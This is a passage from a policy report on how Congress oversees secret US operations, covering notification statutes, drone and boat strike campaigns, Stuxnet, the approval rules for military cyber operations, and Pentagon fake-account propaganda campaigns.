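| Section 396 | Legal reviews of cyber weapons | Combined results every quarter | Defense committees |
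| Section 484 | All offensive and significant defensive cyber operations, including clandestine ones | Quarterly briefing | Defense committees |
| Section 485 | Counterterrorism, irregular warfare and other sensitive activities | Quarterly briefing | Defense committees |
| Section 1631 of the 2020 act | Significant military operations, including all clandestine information operations | Quarterly briefing | Defense committees |
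| Section 398 | A new military information support plan, or a change in an existing plan's scope | Written notice within 48 hours after the plan or change takes effect | Defense committees |
| Section 398 | All such plans conducted during a fiscal year | Annual report within 90 days after the year ends | Defense committees |
| Section 399 | A planned information operation intended to have an effect in a particular country | Before the secretary authorises it | The senior US diplomat responsible for that country |

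The defense act for 2026, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025 according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), appears to have left the main duties unchanged. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists no change to sections 394, 395, 396 or 484, although it covers only selected provisions. An unofficial, undated copy of the U.S. Code lists no amendment to section 130f after 2021. The AI provisions in the Congressional Research Service's summary cover matters such as security, purchasing and testing, and none adds a duty to tell Congress when an operation uses an AI system. The act for 2027 may bring changes. Committees reported the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization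 Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) in June 2026.

All the notices to Congress in the table come after the event. The Congressional Research Service describes this as the general pattern for secret military operations, whereas covert action normally requires prior notice. The only person who must be told beforehand is the chief of mission in the country concerned, usually the ambassador. The U.S. Code's *Notifications relating to military operations in the information environment* requires the secretary to fully inform the chief of mission before authorising an information operation there, so an ambassador may know about a secret propaganda campaign before any member of Congress does.

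The intelligence committees do not appear in the table. Spanberger (2023), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10*, proposed notifying them along with the defense committees whenever a military information plan used cover identities or people with no visible link to the government. Section 398 in the August 2025 U.S. Code contains no such clause. It does forbid the Defense Department to spend money on clandestine information support operations "designed to influence" American opinion, politics or media. Whether an operation falls under this ban depends on what its planners intended, as with the similar ban for covert action.

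Until 2021, Section 130f exempted operations in Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq, but the current text has no geographical exception. It covers only operations under Title 10, so a raid under the CIA's authority, like the one that killed bin Laden, would fall outside the 48-hour duty. The secretary must also periodically brief the defense committees on the people and equipment the department assigns to sensitive operations, including its support for operations under intelligence law.

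Sections 395 and 396 have required 48-hour notice of many cyber operations since December 2017. Malik and colleagues mistakenly contrast the 48-hour notice for lethal operations with cyber operations, for which they mention only quarterly briefings. The contrast holds only for cyber operations that fall outside both sections, and the number of those operations depends on the definitions.

Section 395 of the U.S. Code covers offensive and defensive operations intended to have a cyber effect on a foreign terrorist organisation or a country, including that country's proxy forces elsewhere. It applies where US forces are not in hostilities with the target, or where the government has not acknowledged the hostilities. The operation must also carry a medium or high rating on at least one of these measures, unless the secretary decides to report it anyway:

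- the estimated collateral effects;
- the intelligence the United States stands to gain or lose;
- the probability of political retaliation;
- the probability of detection, when the planners do not intend detection;
- the collateral effects that result.

The ratings come largely from the people the committees are supposed to oversee. For instance, the statute bases the probability of retaliation on an assessment in the operation's own planning document. If planners rate everything low, the 48-hour duty may never arise.

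The measure of resulting effects is a partial safeguard. Suppose the invented operation against the militants' server had been run by the American military. Nobody planning it had heard of the water utility, so the estimate of collateral effects might well have been low. The utility's loss of its maintenance system could still make the operation reportable if somebody noticed the damage and rated it medium or high. The officer read about the loss in the agent's log the next morning, early enough to meet the deadline. If it had not been recorded there, the committees might not have heard about the operation until the next quarterly briefing, and perhaps never about the utility.

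Some important operations fall outside section 395 even when everyone rates them honestly. *The Bloody Nose* (Ali, 2019) argued that the section would not change the oversight of cyber operations that prepare the ground for conventional attacks. Congress has since rewritten the definition, but the current wording gives the argument some support. An intruder who gains access to a power company's network and waits has not yet tried to achieve an effect there, and may not for years. An operation against a criminal gang that is neither a terrorist organisation nor a state's proxy would also seem to fall outside the section. Section 395 also does not explain when the 48 hours begin for a campaign with no obvious end.

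Section 396, the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for cyber weapons*, covers some operations that section 395 misses, because it applies whoever the target is. But its coverage depends on the tool used. The military must give notice when it uses as a weapon a capability that one of its departments has approved for that purpose. An operator who logs in with a stolen administrator password and shuts a system down with its own controls may not have used such a capability. Both sections exempt covert actions.

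The quarterly briefing under section 484 serves as a backstop because it must cover all offensive cyber operations, however the planners rated them. The defense under secretary for policy, the commander of US Cyber Command and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, or people they designate, must give the briefing. They must describe operations command by command and explain any new presidential directives or delegations of authority. This explanation helps a committee find out who is now allowed to approve what. They must also leave behind a classified summary sheet and an unclassified memorandum.

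The 48-hour notices come sooner, but the law is vaguer about what they must contain. For an information support plan, section 398 requires the objectives, intended audience, methods, cost and expected duration, among other things. Section 395 requires only "notice in writing" and leaves the procedures to the secretary, who must show them to the committees and give 14 days' warning of any change. A committee could therefore receive a notice on time and still be unable to compare what happened with what was approved.

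## How was the drone strike programme overseen?

After 2001 the United States ran two campaigns of drone strikes against al-Qaeda and its allies, often in the same countries. The CIA ran one, and the Joint Special Operations Command, which carried out the bin Laden raid, ran the other. Both used much the same aircraft and missiles, but the CIA's strikes fell under the rules for covert action and the command's under those for military operations. Comparing the campaigns shows how each set of rules worked on nearly identical acts.

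### Two agencies, two sets of overseers

Six days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush signed an order that, according to later press accounts, let the CIA capture or kill members of al-Qaeda abroad. That one order covered hundreds of strikes, and people below the president chose most of the targets. The military relied on a law Congress passed the same month allowing "all necessary and appropriate force" against those involved in the attacks. Ravert (2026), in *Emerging Technology and Presidential War Powers*, describes the law as a sweeping grant of authority that was still in effect more than 20 years later.

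Obama took more of the decisions himself. The New York Times reported in 2012 that he approved every strike in Yemen and Somalia and the riskier third or so of those in Pakistan, and left the rest to the CIA. Both agencies reportedly kept lists of people they could kill. Unnamed officials said they reviewed the lists every six months and removed anyone whom intelligence no longer linked to terrorism, according to press reports cited in *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2010).

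The intelligence committees heard about the CIA's strikes, and the defense committees heard about the military's. Congress did not create the 48-hour notice requirement for lethal military operations until December 2013, over a decade into the campaign. A member of Congress would have needed information from both sets of committees to know how many people the United States had killed in Yemen in 2012, and Ravert notes that the committees shared information poorly.

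The choice of agency also determined what officials could say afterwards. The Pentagon could announce a military strike, but the CIA could not confirm one of its own without giving up the secrecy that made it covert. Chesney reported a lingering suspicion about what law, if any, limited the CIA's use of lethal force, and he wanted Congress to state that the law of war binds every agency. He thought this might already be government policy. Even if it is, an agency that cannot admit to a strike will struggle to persuade anyone that it followed the law.

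### Watching the strikes

In the early years the intelligence committees did very little. A former senior CIA official who left in 2009 said the committees learned of strikes but their staff never came to watch the video, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress zooms in on drone killings* (2012). Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee, changed that, and about once a month aides from both committees drove to CIA headquarters to watch recordings of the latest strikes in a secure room. They also read the intelligence the agency had used to justify each strike, and sometimes saw intercepted phone calls and the CIA's assessment of who had died.

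By February 2013 the Senate committee's staff had held 35 of these meetings, according to a Feinstein press release reproduced in *Feinstein Statement on Intelligence Committee Oversight of Targeted Killings* (Goldsmith, 2013). The committee also received key details of every strike shortly afterwards. The covert action statute does not require such regular reviews, which began because one senator insisted on them.

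Congressional aides could check other accounts of a strike against the recordings. In June 2012, a strike in Pakistan killed al-Qaeda's second-in-command, Abu Yahya al-Libi. News organisations quoted local officials who said that 15 suspected militants had died, but the aides told the Los Angeles Times that the video showed only al-Libi being killed. The public could not check the aides' account because it could not see the video.

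The aides were frank about their limits. "I can watch video all day long -- I'm not an imagery analyst," said one, who added that an untrained viewer could only judge whether the CIA's description reasonably fitted the pictures. Two of the senior Republican aides had spent most of their careers on the agriculture committee. Congressional officials believed that the reviews had made the CIA more careful, but they could hardly name anything it had changed, and a senior aide could not recall seeing anything inappropriate. The strikes may have been careful, but reviewers who depended on the CIA for both the pictures and the explanation may also have had little chance of finding a mistake.

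Video was least useful for signature strikes, in which the CIA attacked armed men because their behaviour fitted a pattern associated with terrorism, without necessarily knowing who they were. A recording shows whether the missile hit the men, but not whether the pattern had identified them correctly. Signature strikes had been common in Pakistan before the administration curbed them, and in 2012 Obama allowed the CIA to carry them out in Yemen. Representative Adam Schiff, who had watched some of the videos, praised the CIA's "extraordinary care" in targeting. But he was not convinced that everyone killed in signature strikes was a militant, and suggested some could have been tribesmen whom terrorists paid for help.

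The committees found the legal reasoning harder to get than the video. From 2010 the Senate committee asked for every opinion on targeted killing by the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department whose advice the executive branch treats as binding. Feinstein sent three letters, each with the committee's senior Republican. In 2012 the committee added a requirement to disclose the opinions to its annual bill, but it was removed before the bill passed. Until February 2013 the committee had seen two of the nine opinions it believed existed. That month its senators were allowed to read two more, on killing American citizens.

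The White House gave way when it needed the Senate to confirm John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, as director of the CIA. A month later Senator Rand Paul delayed the nomination by speaking for 13 hours, demanding to know whether the president could kill a citizen on American soil. The attorney general replied the next day that the president could not do so if the citizen was not engaged in combat. Both times, senators got answers because the president needed their votes.

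### Denials that nobody believed

In January 2010 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the CIA for records about drone strikes. The CIA refused to confirm or deny that it had any. Lawyers call this a "Glomar response", after a ship the agency used in a secret salvage operation in the 1970s. The CIA argued that even admitting to having records would reveal whether it had an "intelligence interest" in drone strikes, which it said was classified.

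By then officials had been discussing the strikes in public for some time, and they continued while the case was in court. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, listed examples in its March 2013 decision in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency*. In 2009 Panetta, then the CIA's director, told an audience that he could not go into particulars because the operations were covert, but then called them very precise and "the only game in town" for disrupting al-Qaeda's leadership. Obama defended drone strikes in a live internet forum, and Brennan devoted a speech to them.

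The judges concluded the CIA was asking them to endorse "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible". They found it hard to believe that an intelligence agency had no interest in the strikes, or that its director had vouched for their precision without reading any documents.

The ACLU won less than that language suggests. The court sent the case back so that the CIA could describe its records in some form and argue for withholding them, and it left open how little the description might contain. It did not order the CIA to release anything, nor did it find that the CIA operated drones, since officials had admitted only that some part of the government did. In a related case in New York, the CIA had already proposed to admit that it had records without giving their number, type or dates. Later in the litigation, the courts let the CIA keep the records secret.

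A government can have a real reason not to confirm what everyone knows. For example, Pakistan's leaders could tolerate a strike more easily if Washington did not announce it. But the policy also limited what overseers could say. Feinstein complained that secrecy made her committee's work difficult to explain, so voters had no good way to judge whether that work was useful.

Another court had meanwhile declined to consider whether a strike was lawful. In August 2010 Nasser al-Aulaqi sued to stop the government from killing his son Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born cleric in Yemen whom officials accused of an operational role in al-Qaeda's branch there. The government would neither confirm nor deny that it had authorised the killing. Judge John Bates found it perplexing that the government needed a judge's approval for electronic surveillance of a citizen overseas but, on its own argument,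 could kill him without a judge reviewing the decision.

Bates nevertheless dismissed the case in December 2010. He ruled that the father had no right to sue on his son's behalf, and that a decision to kill a citizen overseas can in some circumstances be "judicially unreviewable" (Global Issues, *Judge Declines to Rule on Targeted Killings of U.S. Citizens*, 2010). To decide the case, he would have had to judge how closely al-Awlaki was tied to the Yemeni group, and how closely that group was tied to al-Qaeda (Georgetown Law, *al-Aulaqi v. Obama*). He wrote that the merits would have to wait for another day or for a forum other than a court.

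Congress was the other obvious forum, and the Senate Intelligence Committee was already asking for the legal opinions. A CIA-led strike killed al-Awlaki in September 2011, but the committee's members did not read the opinions on killing citizens until about 16 months later. Al-Awlaki's family then lost a second suit, for damages. The judge accepted that a court could hear such a claim but found no legal basis for making officials pay.

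### Rules that each president could rewrite

With the courts mostly uninvolved, the White House set the detailed limits on strikes. In May 2013 Obama approved guidance for strikes outside "areas of active hostilities", meaning away from recognised battlefields. The target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. Officials also had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt. Several agencies reviewed each nominated target, and if their leaders disagreed, the president decided. The White House described these standards as rigorous in a fact sheet quoted in *US Drone Strikes Have Killed as Many as 116 Civilians* (2016), but it did not publish the guidance itself until August 2016, after a lawsuit.

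Executive Order 13732, which Obama signed in July 2016, added an annual public count of strikes and deaths. The count covered the whole government, so it could include the CIA's strikes without identifying them as the CIA's. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, reported 53 strikes for 2016 in the first annual report, *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017).

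Trump undid most of this in his first term. In 2017 he exempted parts of Yemen and Somalia by classing them as areas of active hostilities, and that October he replaced the guidance. His rules dropped the requirement of an imminent threat and the high-level review of individual strikes. They still generally required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, but officials relaxed that standard for adult men in some countries. The public did not see the text until 2021.

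In March 2019 Trump also cancelled the annual count, which his administration had already stopped publishing. A 2017 law still required the Pentagon to report civilian deaths in its own operations, and the White House called the wider count superfluous. That law did not apply to the CIA, so the public lost its only official figure that included the agency's strikes.

Biden's October 2022 policy restored the near-certainty standard and required the president's approval for targets outside recognised war zones. Trump's second administration dropped those limits in early 2025, according to press reports, and gave commanders more freedom to choose targets.

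Over twelve years, the same strike in the same country could have needed the president's approval or only a commander's, depending on the date. None of these changes to the rules needed a vote in Congress. The rules were detailed and may well have mattered more to officials than the statute did, but an overseer could not rely on them because the next president could replace them in secret.

### Why the death counts differ

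The government published its first official totals on the day Obama signed the order. ODNI's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) covers January 2009 to the end of 2015 and excludes Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria.

| | Official count | Independent estimates, as ODNI gives them |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 473 | not given |
| Combatants killed | 2,372 to 2,581 | not given |
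| Non-combatants killed | 64 to 116 | more than 200 to slightly more than 900 |

Even the lowest independent estimate is well above the highest official one. ODNI offered three explanations for the gap. The government had intelligence that outside groups lacked, so it might know that someone they counted as a civilian belonged to an armed group. It had also watched the sites before, during and after the strikes. Finally, terrorist organisations planted false reports in the local media that some outside estimates relied on.

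These are fair points, and the al-Libi strike is an example of the second. But the first depends on how ODNI defined a combatant. It counted people who belonged to a "belligerent party" or took a direct part in hostilities. It denied treating every man of military age near a target as a combatant, and it placed deaths in the non-combatant range when there was too little evidence to decide. Still, someone had to judge whether a man who carried messages or cooked for a militant group belonged to it, and the people who judged this were the ones who had carried out the strike.

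Outsiders could not settle the difference case by case, because the official count gave only totals. It did not address specific incidents or, as Long War Journal's *US government releases data on ‘counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities’* (2016) pointed out, name the countries. Pakistani officials insisted that a strike at Datta Khel in March 2011 hit a tribal council and killed as many as 45 people, most of them unconnected to al-Qaeda, while American officials insisted that the dead were militants. If the Pakistanis were right, this strike alone would account for a large part of the official count of civilian deaths over seven years.

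### Two mistakes

Two strikes went so badly wrong that the government admitted it, one by the CIA and one by the military.

In January 2015 a CIA strike near the Afghanistan-Pakistan border killed Warren Weinstein, an American aid contractor, and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian aid worker, both of whom al-Qaeda was holding hostage. Obama announced their deaths in April, apologised and took full responsibility. He declassified the operation to do so, but did not name the CIA. Officials said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had left them nearly certain that the compound belonged to al-Qaeda and that no civilians were inside. They had not known which individuals were there, so the attack was much like a signature strike. The White House promised a review but does not appear to have published its findings. The United States later paid Lo Porto's family more than a million euros.

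On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a military drone fired at a white car in Kabul that operators had followed for about eight hours. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it a "righteous strike" against a bomber. New York Times reporters then visited the site, obtained security camera footage, and showed that the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group and had been loading water containers. On 17 September the Pentagon admitted that it had killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general told reporters in November that the operators had interpreted what they saw to fit what they expected. The video showed a child two minutes before the launch. The inspector general's investigation found no violation of law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. A lawsuit later led to the release of the video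 and part of an earlier military investigation.

The public learned far more, and sooner, about the military's mistake than about the CIA's. This was partly because the Pentagon could discuss its own operation and release records of it, and partly because Kabul had far more journalists than the Pakistani border. The CIA's error might never have become public if the victims had been Pakistani villagers instead of an American and an Italian whose governments were looking for them. Secret reviews by the committees are supposed to make up for the public's more limited knowledge of CIA strikes, but outsiders can't tell whether they did so in other cases.

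### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 the American military began attacking boats in the Caribbean that it accused of carrying drugs, and later extended the campaign to the eastern Pacific. By 1 December 2026 it had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels, according to *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026). *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) reported that one strike the day before killed six. Nobody denies these operations, and the military posts clips of them online.

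Congressional aides watched recordings of the drone strikes every month, while the programme was kept secret from the public. After the boat strikes, anyone could see edited clips, but members of Congress had to fight for the full video. PBS's *Hegseth tells congressional leaders he is weighing release of boat strike video* describes how they used the annual defence bill in December 2025 to demand the unedited recordings and the orders behind the attacks, threatening to withhold a quarter of defense secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget. The president signed the bill that month. Hegseth had already agreed to show the members of both Armed Services Committees the full video of the first attack, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth to Share Venezuela Boat Strike Video With More Lawmakers* (2025), but he refused to distribute it more widely.

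That first attack mattered because a follow-up strike killed its survivors, which some lawmakers and military experts thought might be a war crime. The Public's Radio's *Top admiral briefs lawmakers on boat strike* reported that Trump said he had not known about the second strike and "wasn't involved in it", and that Hegseth said he had not made the decision. Admiral Frank Bradley had made it, and legislators could question him in person. They disagreed afterwards. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, saw nothing disturbing in what he was shown.

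The administration's legal position has been harder to examine. It notified Congress of the first attack within 48 hours under the War Powers Resolution, which generally gives a president 60 days to stop fighting unless Congress authorises more. In a later notice, it claimed that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, a theory that Just Security observed was absent from the first. When the 60 days were about to expire, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel told lawmakers that the limit did not apply, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. The administration reasoned that the strikes were not "hostilities". The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements* remarked that this is hard to square with a claim to be fighting an armed conflict. The claim of armed conflict supports killing the crews, while denying that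 the strikes are hostilities avoids the need to ask Congress for permission to continue.

The label also affects the casualty figures. According to *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026), the Pentagon claimed in an August 2026 report that the strikes had killed no civilians. The administration classes cartel members as unlawful combatants, so once it decides that everyone on a boat belongs to a cartel, it counts no civilians among the dead. For at least the first two months, it released neither the names of the dead nor details of the drugs.

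The executive branch has its own checks. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told senators in June 2026 that a military lawyer assesses the legality of every strike, and the Pentagon's inspector general planned to evaluate the campaign, according to PBS's *Fact-checking U.S. military boat strikes in the Caribbean and Pacific*. Roza (2026), in *Hegseth calls boat strikes ‘lawful’ and 'successful' after calls for impeachment*, reported that Hegseth was still calling the strikes lawful in November, after some legislators had called for his impeachment. Congress has been told a lot about the campaign but has not gained control over it. Attempts to restrict the strikes had failed by the end of 2025, and they have continued for another year.

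### What the overseers had to work with

A missile strike happens once, at a known time and place, so people can count it and ask about it. After an attack on three vessels on 30 December 2025, reporters needed no secret files to ask Southern Command, which runs the boat campaign, how many people had died. It said 11, eight more than previously reported, according to The Intercept (2026).

Overseers also had the video that crews needed to aim. Because nobody had produced it for a committee, it was a better check on the agency's account than another agency document would have been. It could not show hostages inside a building or what a man on a boat did for a living, but investigators used it to establish that a child had been in view in Kabul.

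The operators had a target in mind before they fired, whether a named person, a compound or, in signature strikes, a group of men who fitted a pattern. An overseer could compare that target with the people who died. The comparison was most useful when the target was a named person and least useful in signature strikes, because the dead could match the pattern and still be the wrong people.

A person also approved each attack. The public often did not know whether that person was the president, a CIA officer or an admiral, but the agency did. A committee could ask who had decided and why, which is harder to answer when software chooses the step that does the harm. Legislators were able to question Bradley only after about three months and pressure from both parties.

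## How have secret cyber and influence operations been overseen?

Secret cyber and influence operations are harder to notice than a missile strike, which leaves wreckage and often witnesses. The victims of a cyber operation may mistake it for a fault, and people who follow a fake social media account may never learn that a government wrote its posts. Overseers therefore depend even more on what officials tell them. Much of what the public knows about these operations has come from journalists, security companies and social media platforms.

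### Stuxnet

In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm built to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It copied itself between Windows computers, often on USB sticks, and searched for a particular arrangement of industrial controllers. When it found that arrangement, it changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges until they failed, while the staff saw normal readings. Outside analysts later estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges.

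Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted to the attack. David Sanger of The New York Times reported in 2012 that the two countries had built the worm together, in a programme that George W. Bush began and Barack Obama continued. According to Sanger, the worm escaped from Natanz in the summer of 2010, apparently on an engineer's computer. Obama asked his advisers whether to shut the programme down, and decided to continue. If Sanger is right, the president approved the operation, soon learned that it had gone beyond the plan, and approved it again. The Church Committee could not establish any president's role in the Castro plots this clearly.

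Waxman, in *Cyberattacks and the Constitution*, cites the worm's accidental worldwide spread as an example of how far a cyberattack's unintended effects can reach. By the end of September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 40 percent of them outside Iran. Most suffered little harm because the worm attacked only a particular arrangement of controllers. Its makers had also set it to stop spreading after 24 June 2012. Anyone who analyzed the code could therefore work out two of the limits they had intended, the target and the duration.

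What Congress knew is much less clear. Malik and colleagues state that no congressional committee was briefed on Stuxnet before its launch, but they cite only Sanger's journalism, which is too little evidence for such a firm claim. If Stuxnet was a covert action, the intelligence committees or the Gang of Eight should normally have been notified. But the notice would have been secret and its recipients could not have disclosed it, so the public record would look much the same whether or not they were notified.

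A complaint by Dianne Feinstein suggests something in between. She chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee when Sanger's book on the programme came out, and she said readers could learn more from it than she had as chair. But the book covered other operations too, so she may not have meant Stuxnet. Malik and colleagues have better support for their observation that no authorisation record has become public, so outsiders cannot identify the unit or commander responsible.

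The best-known prosecution connected with Stuxnet concerned the leak of the operation to the press. James Cartwright, a retired general, pleaded guilty in 2016 to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters, and Obama pardoned him a few months later.

### Who may approve a military cyber operation?

A 2012 directive from President Obama, leaked by Edward Snowden the next year, required the president to approve any cyber operation likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, property damage or retaliation. Other departments could object before the president decided, and military commanders complained that the process was too slow.

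President Trump replaced the directive in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). Its text is still classified. In March 2020 the Pentagon's general counsel said that the memorandum lets the president delegate defined powers to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive operations. According to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*, the department and US Cyber Command could now start operations without prior White House approval.

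The change suited a new strategy called "defend forward", under which American operators work continuously inside foreign networks. The reasoning, Ravert explains, is that adversaries who must keep defending their own networks have less time to attack American ones. Waxman gives the example of Cyber Command disrupting the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts, before the 2018 midterm elections.

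Lawmakers of both parties complained to The Wall Street Journal in July 2019 that the White House had refused for months to show Congress NSPM-13, the memorandum containing the rules for approving operations. That December, Congress required the secretary of defense to notify both Armed Services committees within 15 days of receiving the power to approve operations from the president. The White House reportedly let some members read the memorandum in March 2020, about 18 months after Trump had signed it. Until then, the committees were hearing about operations but could not tell whether the person who approved them had the power to do so, because they had not seen the rules.

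The same defence act weakened another check by introducing the risk ratings that exempt much cyber activity from 48-hour notice, as Ravert points out. Ravert concludes that Congress pushed for an assertive strategy while undermining the oversight needed to judge whether it worked. West, then a lawyer at Cyber Command, similarly wrote in *The Rise of the “Fifth Fight” in Cyberspace* that the 2018 and 2019 laws gave the military freedom of movement but reduced oversight and public accountability.

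Waxman is less pessimistic, arguing that few cyberattacks amount to war in the constitutional sense and that critics who want Congress to vote on them overlook how much it already shapes cyber policy. The dispute over NSPM-13 partly supports him, because Congress got to see the document and used ordinary legislation to require notice of later delegations. But Waxman concedes that political checks work poorly on attacks that hardly anyone can see.

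### The CIA's 2018 finding

In the same year, Trump reportedly gave the CIA similar freedom. Former officials told Yahoo News in 2020 that he had signed a finding that let the agency itself approve many cyber operations that the National Security Council would previously have debated. They said it was aimed at countries such as Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. It also reportedly reduced the evidence the CIA needed before attacking banks, charities or media organisations that it suspected of working for those governments. By 2020, the agency had carried out at least a dozen operations under the finding.

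In principle, the finding created a better record than NSPM-13, because it required the president's signature and notice to the intelligence committees. But Trump had apparently approved a category of operations and let the CIA choose among them, as Bush's 2001 order had done for drone strikes. The committees would then hear of a particular operation in advance only if the executive branch judged it a significant new step, and nobody has said publicly how often that happened.

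In 2019, Trump authorised the CIA to spread disparaging stories about Xi Jinping's government through false identities on Chinese social media, according to Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024). It is not publicly known whether this campaign relied on the 2018 finding or needed its own.

### Approval in 2025 and 2026

President Biden's administration reviewed NSPM-13, and CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported in November 2022 that Biden was expected to leave most of the military's powers in place. Any changes he made to the text remain secret.

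An episode early in Trump's second term showed how much now depends on the secretary of defense. Associated Press' *Hegseth orders suspension of Pentagon's offensive cyberoperations against Russia* cited an unnamed US official who confirmed that Pete Hegseth had paused Cyber Command's offensive operations against Russia, in an order that did not affect the CIA. The Pentagon then publicly denied that there had been a pause. Members of the defense committees could ask about the matter in a classified briefing, but voters had only the two contradictory accounts.

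The number of operations is also growing. General Joshua Rudd, who heads Cyber Command, told senators in April 2026 that it had carried out more than 8,000 cyber missions in 2025, a quarter more than the year before (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command*, 2026). Rudd did not define "mission", and many were probably defensive. Even so, 8,000 a year is about 22 a day, far too many for a president to review individually, which is probably the best argument for delegation. The committees cannot review each one either.

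At the same hearing, Senator Jack Reed said the committee had received closed briefings on the cyber side of Midnight Hammer, the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Absolute Resolve, the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Both operations were widely known, so senators knew to ask about them, but they wouldn't know to ask about a small operation that nobody noticed.

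In August 2026 Trump opened this work to private companies through a White House memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*. It sets up a programme for vetted American firms to spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups' computers under government control. The programme's two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must review every operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. They may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

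The memorandum also requires a company that discovers it has exceeded the approved limits to stop, limit the intrusion's effect on private data, and immediately notify the programme's coordination centre, which tells the Justice Department. Few public rules on secret operations are this specific. But the rule works only if the company notices its mistake and reports itself, and the government may require it to post a bond of at least $1 million that it would lose for breaching its contract.

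The directors must report on the programme every year to two White House officials. The public text mentions no role for Congress and no report to any of its committees, although there is also a classified annex. Because law enforcement agencies run the programme, its operations may not be subject to the military reporting duties. Officials could argue that the operations are exempt from the covert action rules too, since the statute also excludes "traditional" law enforcement. It is at least doubtful that hiring a company to break into foreign computers counts as traditional law enforcement.

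Another clause makes mistakes about the target more likely by requiring officials to assume that a criminal group is independent of any foreign government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. An operation approved against fraudsters could therefore hit a foreign intelligence service that was using them as cover. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* says the memo lacks details that will determine whether the effort succeeds.

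### The fake accounts of 2022

In August 2022, the social network analysis company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory described a set of fake accounts that had promoted American interests for about five years. Twitter and Meta had removed the accounts and given the researchers the data. Many of the accounts posed as local people or independent news outlets in Central Asia and the Middle East, and criticised Russia, China and Iran.

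The accounts seem to have attracted little attention. The researchers examined nearly 300,000 tweets from 146 accounts and found an average of about 0.5 likes and 0.02 retweets per tweet. Fewer than a fifth of the fake accounts they identified had more than 1,000 followers. The two most popular Twitter accounts in the data openly declared a connection to the US military. Meta reported that about 22,000 accounts had followed at least one of the Facebook pages.

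Graphika and Stanford did not name the organisation responsible. Twitter listed the United States and Britain as the accounts' presumed countries of origin, and that November Meta linked its part of the network to people associated with the US military. No public document shows who approved the accounts. The Washington Post had reported in September that Colin Kahl, then under secretary of defense for policy, had ordered the military commands to give a full account of their secret online operations. Since the Pentagon's policy chief had to ask for this information, Congress is unlikely to have known much more.

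### The campaign against Chinese vaccines

The Pentagon's review also covered a campaign the public did not yet know about. In spring 2020, military staff and contractors at an air force base in Tampa, Florida, began posing as Filipinos online to disparage the medical aid China was sending to the Philippines. They targeted masks and test kits, then Sinovac, the first vaccine available there. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation. A typical post said in Tagalog that the virus and the vaccine both came from China and that readers should not trust China.

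By that summer, US Central Command was running its own version targeting Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East. Its accounts exploited the fear that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin, which Sinovac denied using.

In 2019, Mark Esper, then secretary of defense, signed a secret order that gave competition with China and Russia the same priority as active combat. The order allowed commanders to run psychological operations against those countries without the approval of US embassies. General Jonathan Braga, who led special operations forces in the Pacific, then pressed Washington for such a campaign. At least six senior State Department officials objected during video calls that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear. Their opposition might have ended the plan before Esper's order, but the military could now override it. Reuters did not establish who, if anyone, at the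 Pentagon specifically approved using the campaign to discourage people from taking a vaccine.

"We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective," an officer involved told Reuters. The CIA's hunt for bin Laden had recently shown the risk to public health. The agency had used a fake hepatitis vaccination programme in Pakistan, and exposure of the programme contributed to attacks on polio vaccinators. In 2014 the White House promised that the CIA would not use vaccination programmes in its operations again, but the promise did not cover the Pentagon or propaganda about vaccines.

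Facebook's staff easily identified the fake accounts, and its executives complained to the Pentagon in summer 2020. The Pentagon promised to stop spreading propaganda about COVID but did not. Early in 2021 the company raised the matter with Biden's National Security Council, which ordered the military that spring to end all messages against vaccines. Reuters found that some of these messages continued through April and that other deceptive posts about COVID continued into the summer. The Pentagon later told Philippine officials that its messages about vaccines and the origins of COVID had stopped in August 2021, according to The Express Tribune.

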